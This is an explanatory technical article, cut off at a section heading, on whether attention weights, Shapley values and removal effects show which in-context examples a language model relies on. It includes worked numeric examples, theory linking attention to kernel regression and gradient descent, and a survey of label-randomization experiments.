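# Do Example Weights Show Which In-Context Examples a Model Relies On?

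## What example weights are and what it means to rely on an example

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do a task from worked examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. Many methods give each example a score meant to show how important it is for the answer. Researchers call these scores attention weights, attributions, influences or Shapley values, depending on how they are computed, and "example weight" here covers all of them. These scores do not all measure the same thing, and some do not measure anything about the answer in question.

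Suppose a prompt contains ten examples like those that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) opens with. Each has a short sentence, an arrow and an invented label, which is "bar" for five of them and "foo" for the other five. A sentence about cold soup and a rude waiter is labeled "bar", and one about a gorgeous evening with old friends is labeled "foo". The prompt ends with a sentence about a place the writer would not go back to, followed by an arrow and no label, and the model answers "bar". Someone then runs an attribution tool, which produces a chart with a score for each example. The cold soup example scores three times as high as any other, and the pleasant evenings score close to zero. The chart's caption reads "examples that most influenced the prediction".

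We can't tell from the chart whether the model would have answered differently without the line about the cold soup unless we know how the tool produced its numbers. The other four complaints would still have been in the prompt, and the model might have given the same answer. The chart looks right because most people would have picked the cold soup too.

### The parts of a prompt

Prompting with examples became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which tested the language model GPT-3 with no examples, one example, and as many as fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters did not change in any of the three conditions.

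A prompt of this kind has a fairly rigid layout. In the format of *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), each example is a block with an instruction, the input text, and a line that starts with a key such as "Answer:" and ends with the correct label. The final block looks the same except that its label is blank. The experimenter then compares the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted labels and takes the most likely one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, write the whole thing as

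$$(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n), x_{n+1}$$

where each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is a prompt example and $x_{n+1}$ is the query, the new input that the model must answer. Separators stand between input and label and between one example and the next. The prediction comes out at the very last separator, which in the restaurant case is the final arrow.

Because the labels in that case are invented, nothing in the model's training ties "bar" to bad meals, and the model has to get the mapping from the prompt. If the labels had been "negative" and "positive", the model could perhaps have answered without any examples, and the accurate weight for every example might then be close to zero.

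In-context examples can also be rows of a table. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained model that receives a table in which only some rows have labels and predicts the missing labels. The labelled rows are the prompt examples, and each unlabelled row is a query. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes three such models. TabPFNv2 and Mitra keep a separate vector for every cell, while TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single vector. Unlike the examples in a written prompt, the rows may number in the thousands, and their order should make no difference.

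### One attention head, step by step

Nearly all of these models are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and revises the vectors layer by layer. Most of the computation in a layer happens at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, so any influence the prompt examples have on the answer must pass through attention at some point. This is the main reason people look there for example weights.

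Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the computation of a single attention head. Take the last position in the prompt, $i$, where the model is about to produce its label. The head multiplies the vector at that position by a learned matrix to get a query vector $q_i$ (which has nothing to do with "query" in the sense of the new input). It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by two further matrices, and so gets a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each. The dot product of query vector and key, which is large when the two point the same way, gives a score:

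$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the head uses the shares to form a weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

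The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. A final matrix maps the sum back to the original vector's dimension, and the model adds the result to the vector already at position $i$.

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the values are single numbers rather than vectors, say 0.1, 2 and 1. Each position contributes its attention weight times its value to the sum, so the contributions are about 0.07, 0.49 and 0.09. The first position has by far the largest attention weight but contributes the least.

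Because softmax shares must add up to one, a head also cannot give zero weight to everything, even when nothing in the prompt is useful. Gao and Gao describe heads that put their leftover attention on the first position of the prompt. If an analyst drops that position and rescales the other weights so that the ten examples' weights add up to 100%, the chart will have tall bars however little the examples mattered.

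The description so far covers a single head. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads in each attention layer and six layers in each of its two halves. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model that Gao and Gao study, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in total, each with its own attention weight from the final arrow to every earlier token. Each layer also builds on the output of earlier layers, so by the middle of the network the vector at the label of example seven may already contain information that earlier heads brought over from example two. A head that attends to example seven may therefore also collect information from example two.

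### Where example weights come from

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the general setup, in which a method takes a response and a list of context units, which may be documents or in-context examples, and assigns a real number to each unit. This description does not specify where the number comes from, and there are four main sources.

One way to get example weights is to run the model once and reduce its attention weights to one number per example. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) takes the mean weight from the generated tokens to all tokens of an example, across every layer and head. The attention baseline in *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also averages over heads and layers but sums over the tokens of each passage, which favours long passages. Wang and colleagues use only a small set of heads that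 they had identified as important for the task, and Biloš and colleagues use the row-to-row weights at a single late layer of TabPFNv2. These choices can produce quite different example weights from the same run. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, but since 2019 others have disputed whether attention weights explain anything. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) summarizes that dispute.

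Some example weights are learned to raise accuracy. *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* (2023) uses a search procedure to find a vector of weights, one per example, that makes the model perform better. The model applies them by scaling the keys or the attention weights of each example. In the related *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026), the user supplies a weight for each row, as in ordinary weighted regression, and the weight enters every attention head in every layer. Weights like these are inputs to the model, whereas the bars of an explanatory chart are supposed to come out of it. A weight of 2 on the cold soup example means that a person or a search algorithm chose to scale that example up. It doesn't show how much the unweighted model relied on the example.

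**Some weights are measured by changing the prompt.** The analyst alters the examples, runs the model again and records how the answer changes. The simplest version removes one example at a time, and the resulting change is that example's removal effect. The Shapley value averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the examples could have been added. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random subsets, fit a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities and use its coefficients as the scores. The linear model is a substitute for the real model, but it is fitted to what the real model did when parts of its input were removed.

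**Estimated from gradients or a substitute model.** These methods predict the effect of an intervention, such as removing an example, without carrying it out. *DETAIL* (2024) and *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) both run the model once, take the internal vectors it computed for the examples, and fit a small regression from those vectors to the labels. They then use a formula called an influence function to estimate how the regression's error on the query would change if one example counted slightly more. Other methods skip the regression and use gradients of the model's own output with respect to its input.

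An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot show that an example pushed the model away from its answer. Removal effects and influence estimates can show this because they can be negative.

### Reliance

"The model used this example" can mean several things, and a definition that one can test is worth more than one that merely sounds deep. A model relies on an example for an answer if a stated change to that example would change the answer or its probability. Write $S$ for the original set of examples, $S'$ for the set after the change to example $i$, $x_q$ for the query and $\hat{y}$ for the answer the model gave. The size of the effect is then

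$$\Delta_i = \log p(\hat{y} \mid S, x_q) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid S', x_q)$$

If deleting the cold soup example lowers the probability of "bar" from 0.9 to 0.6, $\Delta_i$ is about 0.41. The model relied on the example for its confidence, but it would still answer "bar" without it, because there are only two labels. If the probability fell to 0.4 instead, the model's answer would change.

The definition includes the word "stated" because a model can be sensitive to one change to an example and not to another. Removing the line, switching its label to "foo", and replacing it with a different complaint are three separate changes, so a claim of reliance is incomplete without specifying the change.

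In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues more generally that scores on parts of an input have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the quantity the scores explain, what stays fixed, which output is at issue, how the model generates it, and which parts may receive credit. Most of these are clear for a one-word label but not for longer answers, because every word the model has written becomes input for the next. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" into French. The French words already written help to predict that "noir" comes next, while its meaning comes from "black" in the prompt. A method that may credit both will give different scores from one that may credit only the prompt, and neither is wrong.

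### What reliance is easily confused with

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct, and that researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the model's highlights with human ones or by asking people directly. The restaurant chart is plausible, but we don't yet know whether it is faithful.

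Asking users whether a chart helped them does not show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to how the model reached its answers. They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

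Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Benihaddadene and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the rank correlation between their scores and the effects of removing each example, which is a sensible proxy if removal is the change one cares about. Reliance is a useful concept here because it gives us a prediction to test in place of a process we can't observe. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others, which one can test by erasing those parts. They also want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere. A bar chart that gets the top three examples right but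 misorders the rest may be good enough for some purposes.

Whether a model relies on an example is also different from whether the example is useful in general. An example is useful if having it in the prompt tends to improve answers across many queries. The cold soup example might raise accuracy over a hundred restaurant reviews but make no difference to this one, because the other complaints were enough. A model can also rely heavily on a harmful example, as when a mislabelled one tips it into a wrong answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between sources that cause a statement and sources that merely support it. When a model misreads a passage and says something false as a result, the passage caused the statement but doesn't support it.

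Similarity to the query is probably the most tempting stand-in, because it makes the cold soup look like the obvious choice. Systems that pick examples automatically often rank them by a score $s(x_q, x_i)$ that measures how alike two texts are, and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) warns that such scores may not reflect how much an example helps the prediction. The formula contains the query and the example's input, but neither the example's label nor the model that will answer, so changing either of those leaves the score unchanged.

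### Who needs to know, and what they can get at

Someone debugging a prompt wants to know which line to fix to correct a wrong answer. They need to measure reliance in the sense just defined, under whichever change they could actually make. Someone cleaning data has a looser requirement. Benihaddadene and colleagues point out that people often assemble the examples for a tabular model from whatever labelled data they have, errors included. A score that ranks the mislabelled rows at the top is enough for finding those errors, even if it gives little information about any particular prediction.

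An auditor has the strictest need. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, worse than no explanation, because the judge will act on it.

What these people can compute depends on their access to the model. To get attention weights, hidden vectors or gradients, they need a copy of the model to run or an operator willing to share them. Using learned weights of the kind described above also requires the ability to alter the attention computation. To test a change to the prompt, they only need to send the altered version and see the probability of the original answer. Some interfaces return text without probabilities. In that case, they can check whether the answer changes,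 or sample many times and count how often the original answer appears.

Removing each example in turn takes one extra run per example. That is only ten runs for a prompt with ten examples, but 4,096 for a table of 4,096 labelled rows, and TICDA sets out to avoid this repetition. *DETAIL* handles closed models differently, by computing the scores on an open model and using them to choose examples for the closed one. This may work well for choosing examples, but the scores are at best indirect evidence of what the closed model relied on, because they came from a different model.

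## Deciding which question a weight should answer

Suppose a model had no hidden layers and its answer was a weighted vote over the example labels. The weights would then fully describe how it used the examples, but they would directly give the effect of only one kind of change to the prompt. Anyone who read them as the effect of a different change could rank the examples wrongly.

### Relabelling and removal in a weighted vote

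Code "bar" as 1 and "foo" as 0, and let the prediction be

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The model answers "bar" when $\hat{y}$ is above one half. Switching label $j$ from 0 to 1 changes only that label's term in the sum, so the prediction rises by exactly $w_j$. Switching it from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by the same amount. In this model, the weight is therefore the size of the relabelling effect.

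Removal takes one more step. Without example $j$ the remaining weights add up to $1 - w_j$, and the model has to divide by that total to turn them back into shares:

$$\hat{y}_{-j} = \frac{\hat{y} - w_j y_j}{1 - w_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-j} = \frac{w_j\,(y_j - \hat{y})}{1 - w_j}$$

The removal effect depends on both the example's weight and the distance between its label and the prediction. Removing an example that agrees with a confident prediction changes the prediction little unless the example's weight is very large, because the other examples would have produced nearly the same result. Removing an example that disagrees has a larger effect for the same weight.

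Take four examples with weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and labels 1, 1, 0 and 0. The prediction is 0.80.

| Example | Weight | Label | Prediction after relabelling | Prediction after removal | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.600 | +0.200 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.714 | +0.086 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.941 | −0.141 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.842 | −0.042 |

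The third example has half the weight of the second, but removing it moves the prediction much further and in the opposite direction. The weights alone don't show the direction of either effect.

Removing any one of the four examples doesn't bring the prediction below one half, so the model would still answer "bar". Relabelling the first example lowers the prediction to 0.30 and changes the answer to "foo". The answer therefore depends on the first example if the change considered is relabelling, but not if it is removal. If all four labels were 1, every removal effect would be zero, but the weights would be the same as before.

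Working out removal effects from a list of weights and labels also requires knowing what the model does with the weights that remain. If the model did not rescale them, removing an example would subtract $w_j y_j$, and the four effects would be 0.50, 0.30, 0 and 0.

### Examples that act together

If we add an exact copy of the first example to the prompt and the model gives both copies the same raw score, each gets a third of the total weight and the prediction rises to 0.867. Removing one copy brings the prediction back to 0.80, an effect of 0.067, whereas removing the example before it was copied had an effect of 0.200. Removing both copies lowers the prediction to 0.60, an effect of 0.267, which is twice the sum of the two separate effects. The example's content matters as much as before, but removing one copy has less effect because the other remains.

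In the extreme case, either of two examples is enough for the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, removing either example alone leaves the score at 1, so both removal effects are 0. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the general point that two inputs can play an identical and critical role and still both get leave-one-out scores of zero.

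If the model needs both examples, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, although the whole prompt raised the score by only 1. Removal effects overcount in this way when examples depend on each other, and they undercount when examples overlap.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes the overlapping case for training data that falls into groups, where one point is enough to cover its group. Every point in a group of two or more has a removal effect of exactly zero, so ranking them by removal effect orders them arbitrarily. The same could happen with the restaurant prompt. If any one of its five complaints is enough to produce the answer, each will have a removal effect of zero, even if deleting all five together would change the answer.

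### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, an example's average contribution over all the orders in which the examples could arrive, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the examples in the set $S$ are in the prompt. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives the formula for $n$ players, here the examples $N$:

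$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the examples in $S$ are added before example $i$. The order in which examples are added need not match their order in the prompt.

When either of two examples is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each Shapley value is 1/2. When the model needs both, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each Shapley value is again 1/2. If any one of five interchangeable complaints were enough, each would get 1/5.

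Shapley values sum to the difference between the output with all the examples and the output with none, so overlapping examples no longer get zero credit, and examples that only work together no longer each get credit for the whole effect. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, describe the Shapley value as the only payoff scheme that meets a set of desirable conditions. These usually include giving equal credit to interchangeable examples and no credit to an example that never changes the output. The conditions are good reasons to use Shapley values to divide payments among people who supplied data, which is the problem Jia, Dao and colleagues study. *DemoShapley* (2024) applies the same idea to prompt examples.

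But a value of 1/2 doesn't show whether the model would do as well without the example. Deleting one of the two examples has no effect if either is enough, but removes the whole benefit if both are needed. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the "either is enough" case to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. *MinShap* (2026) gives a less symmetrical example, a chain in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ affects the outcome directly. $X_1$ adds nothing once $X_3$ is known, but it still receives credit from the orders in which it comes first.

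A separate measurement can tell the two cases apart. For a pair of examples, compute

$$v(\{1\}) + v(\{2\}) - v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

The result is +1 when either example alone is enough, −1 when the model needs both, and 0 when their effects add. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses an information-based measure with the same signs to separate search systems that duplicate each other from those that complement each other. A prompt with ten examples has 45 pairs to check, and checking pairs can still miss a group of three or more interchangeable examples.

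Dividing credit equally is also a choice. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind an AI-written search answer, gives more credit to the more relevant source when two overlap. It bases its scores on a language model's ratings of how well each source supports each key point. These scores may be a fair basis for paying publishers, but they measure how well the sources support the answer, not how much the model relied on them to write it.

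Averaging creates another problem. The removal effect from the full prompt counts for only $1/n$ of the average that gives an example's Shapley value, and the rest comes from smaller prompts that were never sent. In the four-example vote, suppose the prediction with no examples is 0.5. The Shapley values are then 0.396, 0.332, −0.258 and −0.170, which sum to the rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The fourth example has a weight of 0.05 and a removal effect of −0.042, but its Shapley value is about four times as large as its removal effect. This is largely because it comes first in a quarter of the orders, where it is the only voter and takes the prediction from 0.5 to 0.

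*DemoShapley* also describes a variant, Beta Shapley, that lets the analyst give more weight to small sets because one example hardly matters in a large set. This makes sense for deciding which examples to collect, but explaining one answer to one prompt calls for giving more weight to large sets.

The exact calculation also needs the output for every subset, which means 1,024 runs for ten examples, compared with eleven for all ten removal effects. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for documents in a prompt, finds the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. Jia and colleagues propose approximations that take less computing time but don't change what the value means.

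### Attention and kernel regression

Statisticians have used weighted votes like the one above since 1964, under the name Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression. The prediction is an average of the known labels, weighted by a function $K$, the kernel, that measures how similar each known input is to the new one:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)}$$

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K = e^{-\lVert x_q - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If all the input vectors have length 1, then $\lVert x_q - x_i \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x_q \cdot x_i$. The constant 2 adds the same factor to the numerator and denominator of each weight, so it cancels, and the weights become a softmax of $x_q \cdot x_i / \sigma^2$. They have the same form as attention weights, with the inputs in place of the query and key vectors.

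The resemblance is limited even in theory. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani, 2025) points out that kernel regression measures similarity from the inputs alone, whereas attention learns from the labels which features matter. Kernel regression also outputs the weighted average directly, while a neural network processes it further. Some tabular models nonetheless behave much like a weighted vote, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) builds such a vote into the model.

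Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the main test for language models in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. They proved that ideal statistical inference from a prompt approaches kernel regression as the number of examples grows, if the training text follows a particular simplified model of language. They then looked for the vote inside GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. For each of its 448 attention heads, they used the highest attention weight within each example as that example's $w_i$ in a vote over the labels, and compared the winner with the model's answer. On a sentiment task, the best head's vote matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time.

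That rate is high, but it comes from the best of 448 heads on a task with two possible answers. A single head chosen for all six tasks matched between 62% and 82% of the time. Such agreement also doesn't show that the answer came through that head. A head could attend mostly to examples with the right label because earlier layers had already computed the answer.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

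Another line of theory derives a similar sum from the way models learn. Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures a model's error on labelled data and adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such step on the prompt examples in a single run. The layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The step adjusts an imaginary small model, while the transformer's own parameters stay fixed.

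Take a small model that predicts $Wx$, start it at $W = 0$, and measure its squared error on $N$ examples. One step of size $\eta$ gives

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i \frac{\eta}{N}\,(x_i \cdot x_q)\, y_i$$

An attention head can compute this sum directly if its keys and query vector carry the inputs and its values carry the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems and compared them with a real gradient step on 10,000 new problems. The predictions were almost identical, and the learned parameters matched the construction after a simple rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can't do better on such problems. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) finds the same algorithm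 in trained networks with no attention layers.

The weight on example $i$ is now $\frac{\eta}{N}(x_i \cdot x_q)$, and it still equals the effect of raising that example's label by 1. But these weights don't add up to 1, and they can be negative when an example's input points away from the query. If $\eta/N$ stays fixed after a removal, the remaining weights aren't rescaled, and the removal effect is $w_j y_j$, which is zero for any example labelled 0. Coding the two labels as −1 and 1 would give those examples an effect again.

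With a second step, the weights no longer belong to any one layer. Write $c$ for $\eta/N$ and $k_{ij}$ for $x_i \cdot x_j$. After two steps the multiplier on label $j$ is

$$c\,\Bigl(2k_{jq} - c\sum_i k_{ij}\,k_{iq}\Bigr)$$

The sum runs over all the examples, so the multiplier for one example depends on how similar it is to the others. The second step corrects for what the first has already fitted, so similar examples have less left to contribute. Relabelling example $j$ still moves the prediction by this multiplier, but the attention scores of either layer alone don't show it. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the kernel view of in-context learning is limited because it comes from looking at only one layer.

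*Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that softmax attention in a classifier with one layer and one head can carry out a gradient step in the space defined by a Gaussian kernel. The step size depends on the prompt and is smaller when many examples lie near the query. Another softmax then turns the label vote into probabilities, with a constant $c_\eta$ that scales the vote. With two labels, relabelling example $j$ shifts the log-odds of the answer by exactly $2c_\eta w_j$.

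The shift in probability is not proportional to an example's weight. With $c_\eta = 5$, the four-example vote gives "bar" a probability of 0.953. Relabelling the third example raises this to 0.989, and relabelling the first lowers it to 0.119. The first example has about three times the weight of the third, but its effect on the probability is more than twenty times as large. Even in this small model, a claim about an example's effect has to specify the scale used to measure it.

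In larger models, the scale used to measure the output can change how a method ranks the parts of a prompt. Nguyen used one gradient-based method to score the parts of 120 prompts, measuring the same output token as a raw score, a log-probability and a probability. The rank correlations between the three orderings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Which assumptions fail in a full transformer

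In the weighted vote, changing a label doesn't change any of the weights, but in a language model it can. Changing "bar" to "foo" also changes the keys, which can change where the model attends. A new label on the second example can also alter the vectors of the third, which attends to the second. Removing an example does more than rescale the remaining weights, because every later example loses something it could attend to and moves to a new position.

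Neither theory explains why the order of the examples matters. A weighted vote gives the same answer in any order, and so does a gradient step that averages over all the examples. But a language model's answer can change with the order, and Han and colleagues list this among the things their theory can't explain. Their theory also can't explain why models often stay accurate when the labels are random. In a true weighted vote, random labels would make the answer random, so a model that still gets it right must be using something other than the vote, presumably what it learned in training.

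*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises the broadest objections to the gradient-descent theory. It distinguishes the claim that some transformer could carry out gradient descent from the claim that models trained on ordinary text do so. The experiments supporting the theory mostly used small transformers trained and tested on the same regression problems, whereas language models learn to predict the next word. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built construction also needs key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zero entries, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. When Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with actual gradient descent on the same examples, the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. I think their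 results count heavily against plain gradient descent on the model's own parameters, and less heavily against some gradient-like procedure within a few layers.

The missing softmax is perhaps the least serious gap, but it remains. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that, in a one-layer setting, softmax attention approaches linear attention as the prompt grows very long. At ordinary lengths the match is looser. *In-context classification* (2026) compared a theory of linear attention with a trained softmax layer and found that they behaved only broadly alike, and that the softmax layer's outputs varied noticeably less.

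The vote is still useful as a hypothesis to test. If a model combines its examples this way, relabelling example $j$ reveals $w_j$, and the removal formula then predicts the effect of removing that example. An analyst can make both changes and compare the predicted effect of removal with the measured one. If the prediction fails, the weights don't capture the whole computation, and the analyst should directly measure whichever effect the claim is about.

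### Matching the claim to the measurement

The table pairs claims that people make about prompt examples with the quantity that would support each one.

| Claim | Quantity that would support it |
|---|---|
| "With a different label on this example, the answer would have changed." | Relabelling effect |
| "Without this example, the answer would have changed." | Removal effect |
| "The answer depended on these examples as a group." | Effect of removing the whole group at once |
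| "Either of these two examples would have been enough." | Output with each one alone, with both, and with neither |
| "This example earned this share of the improvement from the prompt." | Shapley value, with the output for an empty prompt stated |
| "This head gathered information mostly from this example's position." | Attention weight together with the size of the value vector |

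## Removing examples from the prompt and measuring the change

Most measurements that support claims about prompt examples involve removing part of the prompt and rerunning the model. It makes sense to start with the largest removal, which requires one extra run and gives a reference point for judging the smaller ones.

### Remove all the examples first

The analyst deletes all the examples and keeps the instruction, the list of permitted labels and the query. The analyst then runs the model once and records the probability of the original answer. The difference between this probability and the one under the full prompt is the total effect of the examples on that answer.

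Scores that have been rescaled to add up to 1 can't be interpreted without the total effect, which is the change in the answer's probability when all the examples are removed. Suppose the full prompt gives the answer a probability of 0.930, and removing three examples in turn lowers it by 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001. Rescaled, these effects become 60%, 30% and 10%, and a chart of them makes the first example look important. But if the probability with no examples is 0.929, the total effect is only 0.001 and none of the three mattered. A chart should therefore show the unscaled effects and the total effect alongside any shares.

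A total effect near zero usually means the model would have given the same answer anyway, because it learned the task in training or because the answer is its default. It can also occur when individual effects cancel, as when one example raises the probability of the answer by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. Removing the examples one at a time would reveal this. If the total effect is large but every single removal has a small effect, the examples probably provide much of the same information.

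*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* studied the first of these situations by controlling what the model knew. Each prompt held a cybersecurity question and six supporting passages. Three passages came from text the researchers then used to fine-tune the model, and three came from text it never saw. After fine-tuning, the scores from three removal-based methods shifted down. The passage rankings also changed, and agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings.

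The paper counts this as a failure because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model has already learned its contents. As a measure of reliance, though, the lower score is correct, since the model can now answer without the passage. But a low score alone doesn't show whether a passage was irrelevant or already learned. When the researchers tried to use the scores to tell learned passages from new ones, they were right about half the time, which is chance. For a single answer, running the model with no examples is a more direct check.

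### How much of the effect comes from the labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) also tested prompts with no examples. They compared these with prompts containing 16 correctly labelled examples and prompts containing 16 examples with randomly drawn labels. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of reading off the answer. The models generally performed much better with correctly labelled examples than with none. Randomizing the labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

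Min and colleagues concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing the permitted labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Two further experiments supported this. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly, and replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried.

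These averages over many queries can hide changes to individual answers, because some answers become wrong while others become right. There were also exceptions at the time, such as GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

Later work has considerably narrowed the conclusion. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models do use the labels in a prompt and can learn new tasks from them, but that preferences from training persist no matter how many examples contradict them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested such contradictions by systematically swapping labels, for instance "positive" with "negative". According to its title, small models "cannot flip their labels".

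The kind of wrong label matters too. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) repeated the random-label condition and compared it with prompts where all eight examples had the same label, the opposite of the right answer. With the same-label prompts, accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six models tested, which had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike same-label prompts, random labels show the model all the possible labels and, in a two-label task, are correct about half the time by chance.

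Results also vary by task. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio examples and found that models still followed the required output format. Their speech recognition got noticeably worse, but their recognition of emotion in speech stayed about the same.

Labels clearly matter in some current uses. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models sort political texts into categories, giving them as examples the labelled texts most similar to the one being sorted. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, adding 20 such examples to a prompt that already defined the categories raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.548 to 0.774, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers swapped two labels but kept the texts and their order fixed, predictions moved towards the swapped labels. On the two tasks with large gains, a simple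 vote among the similar texts' labels, without a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons.

In mathematical reasoning, the total effect of the examples can be close to zero. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested then-recent models, including the Qwen2.5 family, on school-level and competition problems. Eight worked solutions in the prompt generally helped no more than an instruction to reason step by step, and sometimes made results worse. Replacing half the words in the solutions with "XXX" made little difference in most cases. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained from the examples.

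At first the examples had seemed to help the newer models too. The usual scoring script took the last number in the output as the answer, but models given no examples tended to box their answer and sometimes wrote other numbers after it. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the script, the prompt without examples did best on the school-level problems. An analyst can make the same mistake with a single prompt by counting a change in format as a change in the answer. For a classification prompt, comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels avoids most of this problem.

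Removing an example takes away its text, its label and its demonstration of the format at once. To find out which of these mattered, the analyst has to change them separately, as in these experiments.

### Remove one example at a time

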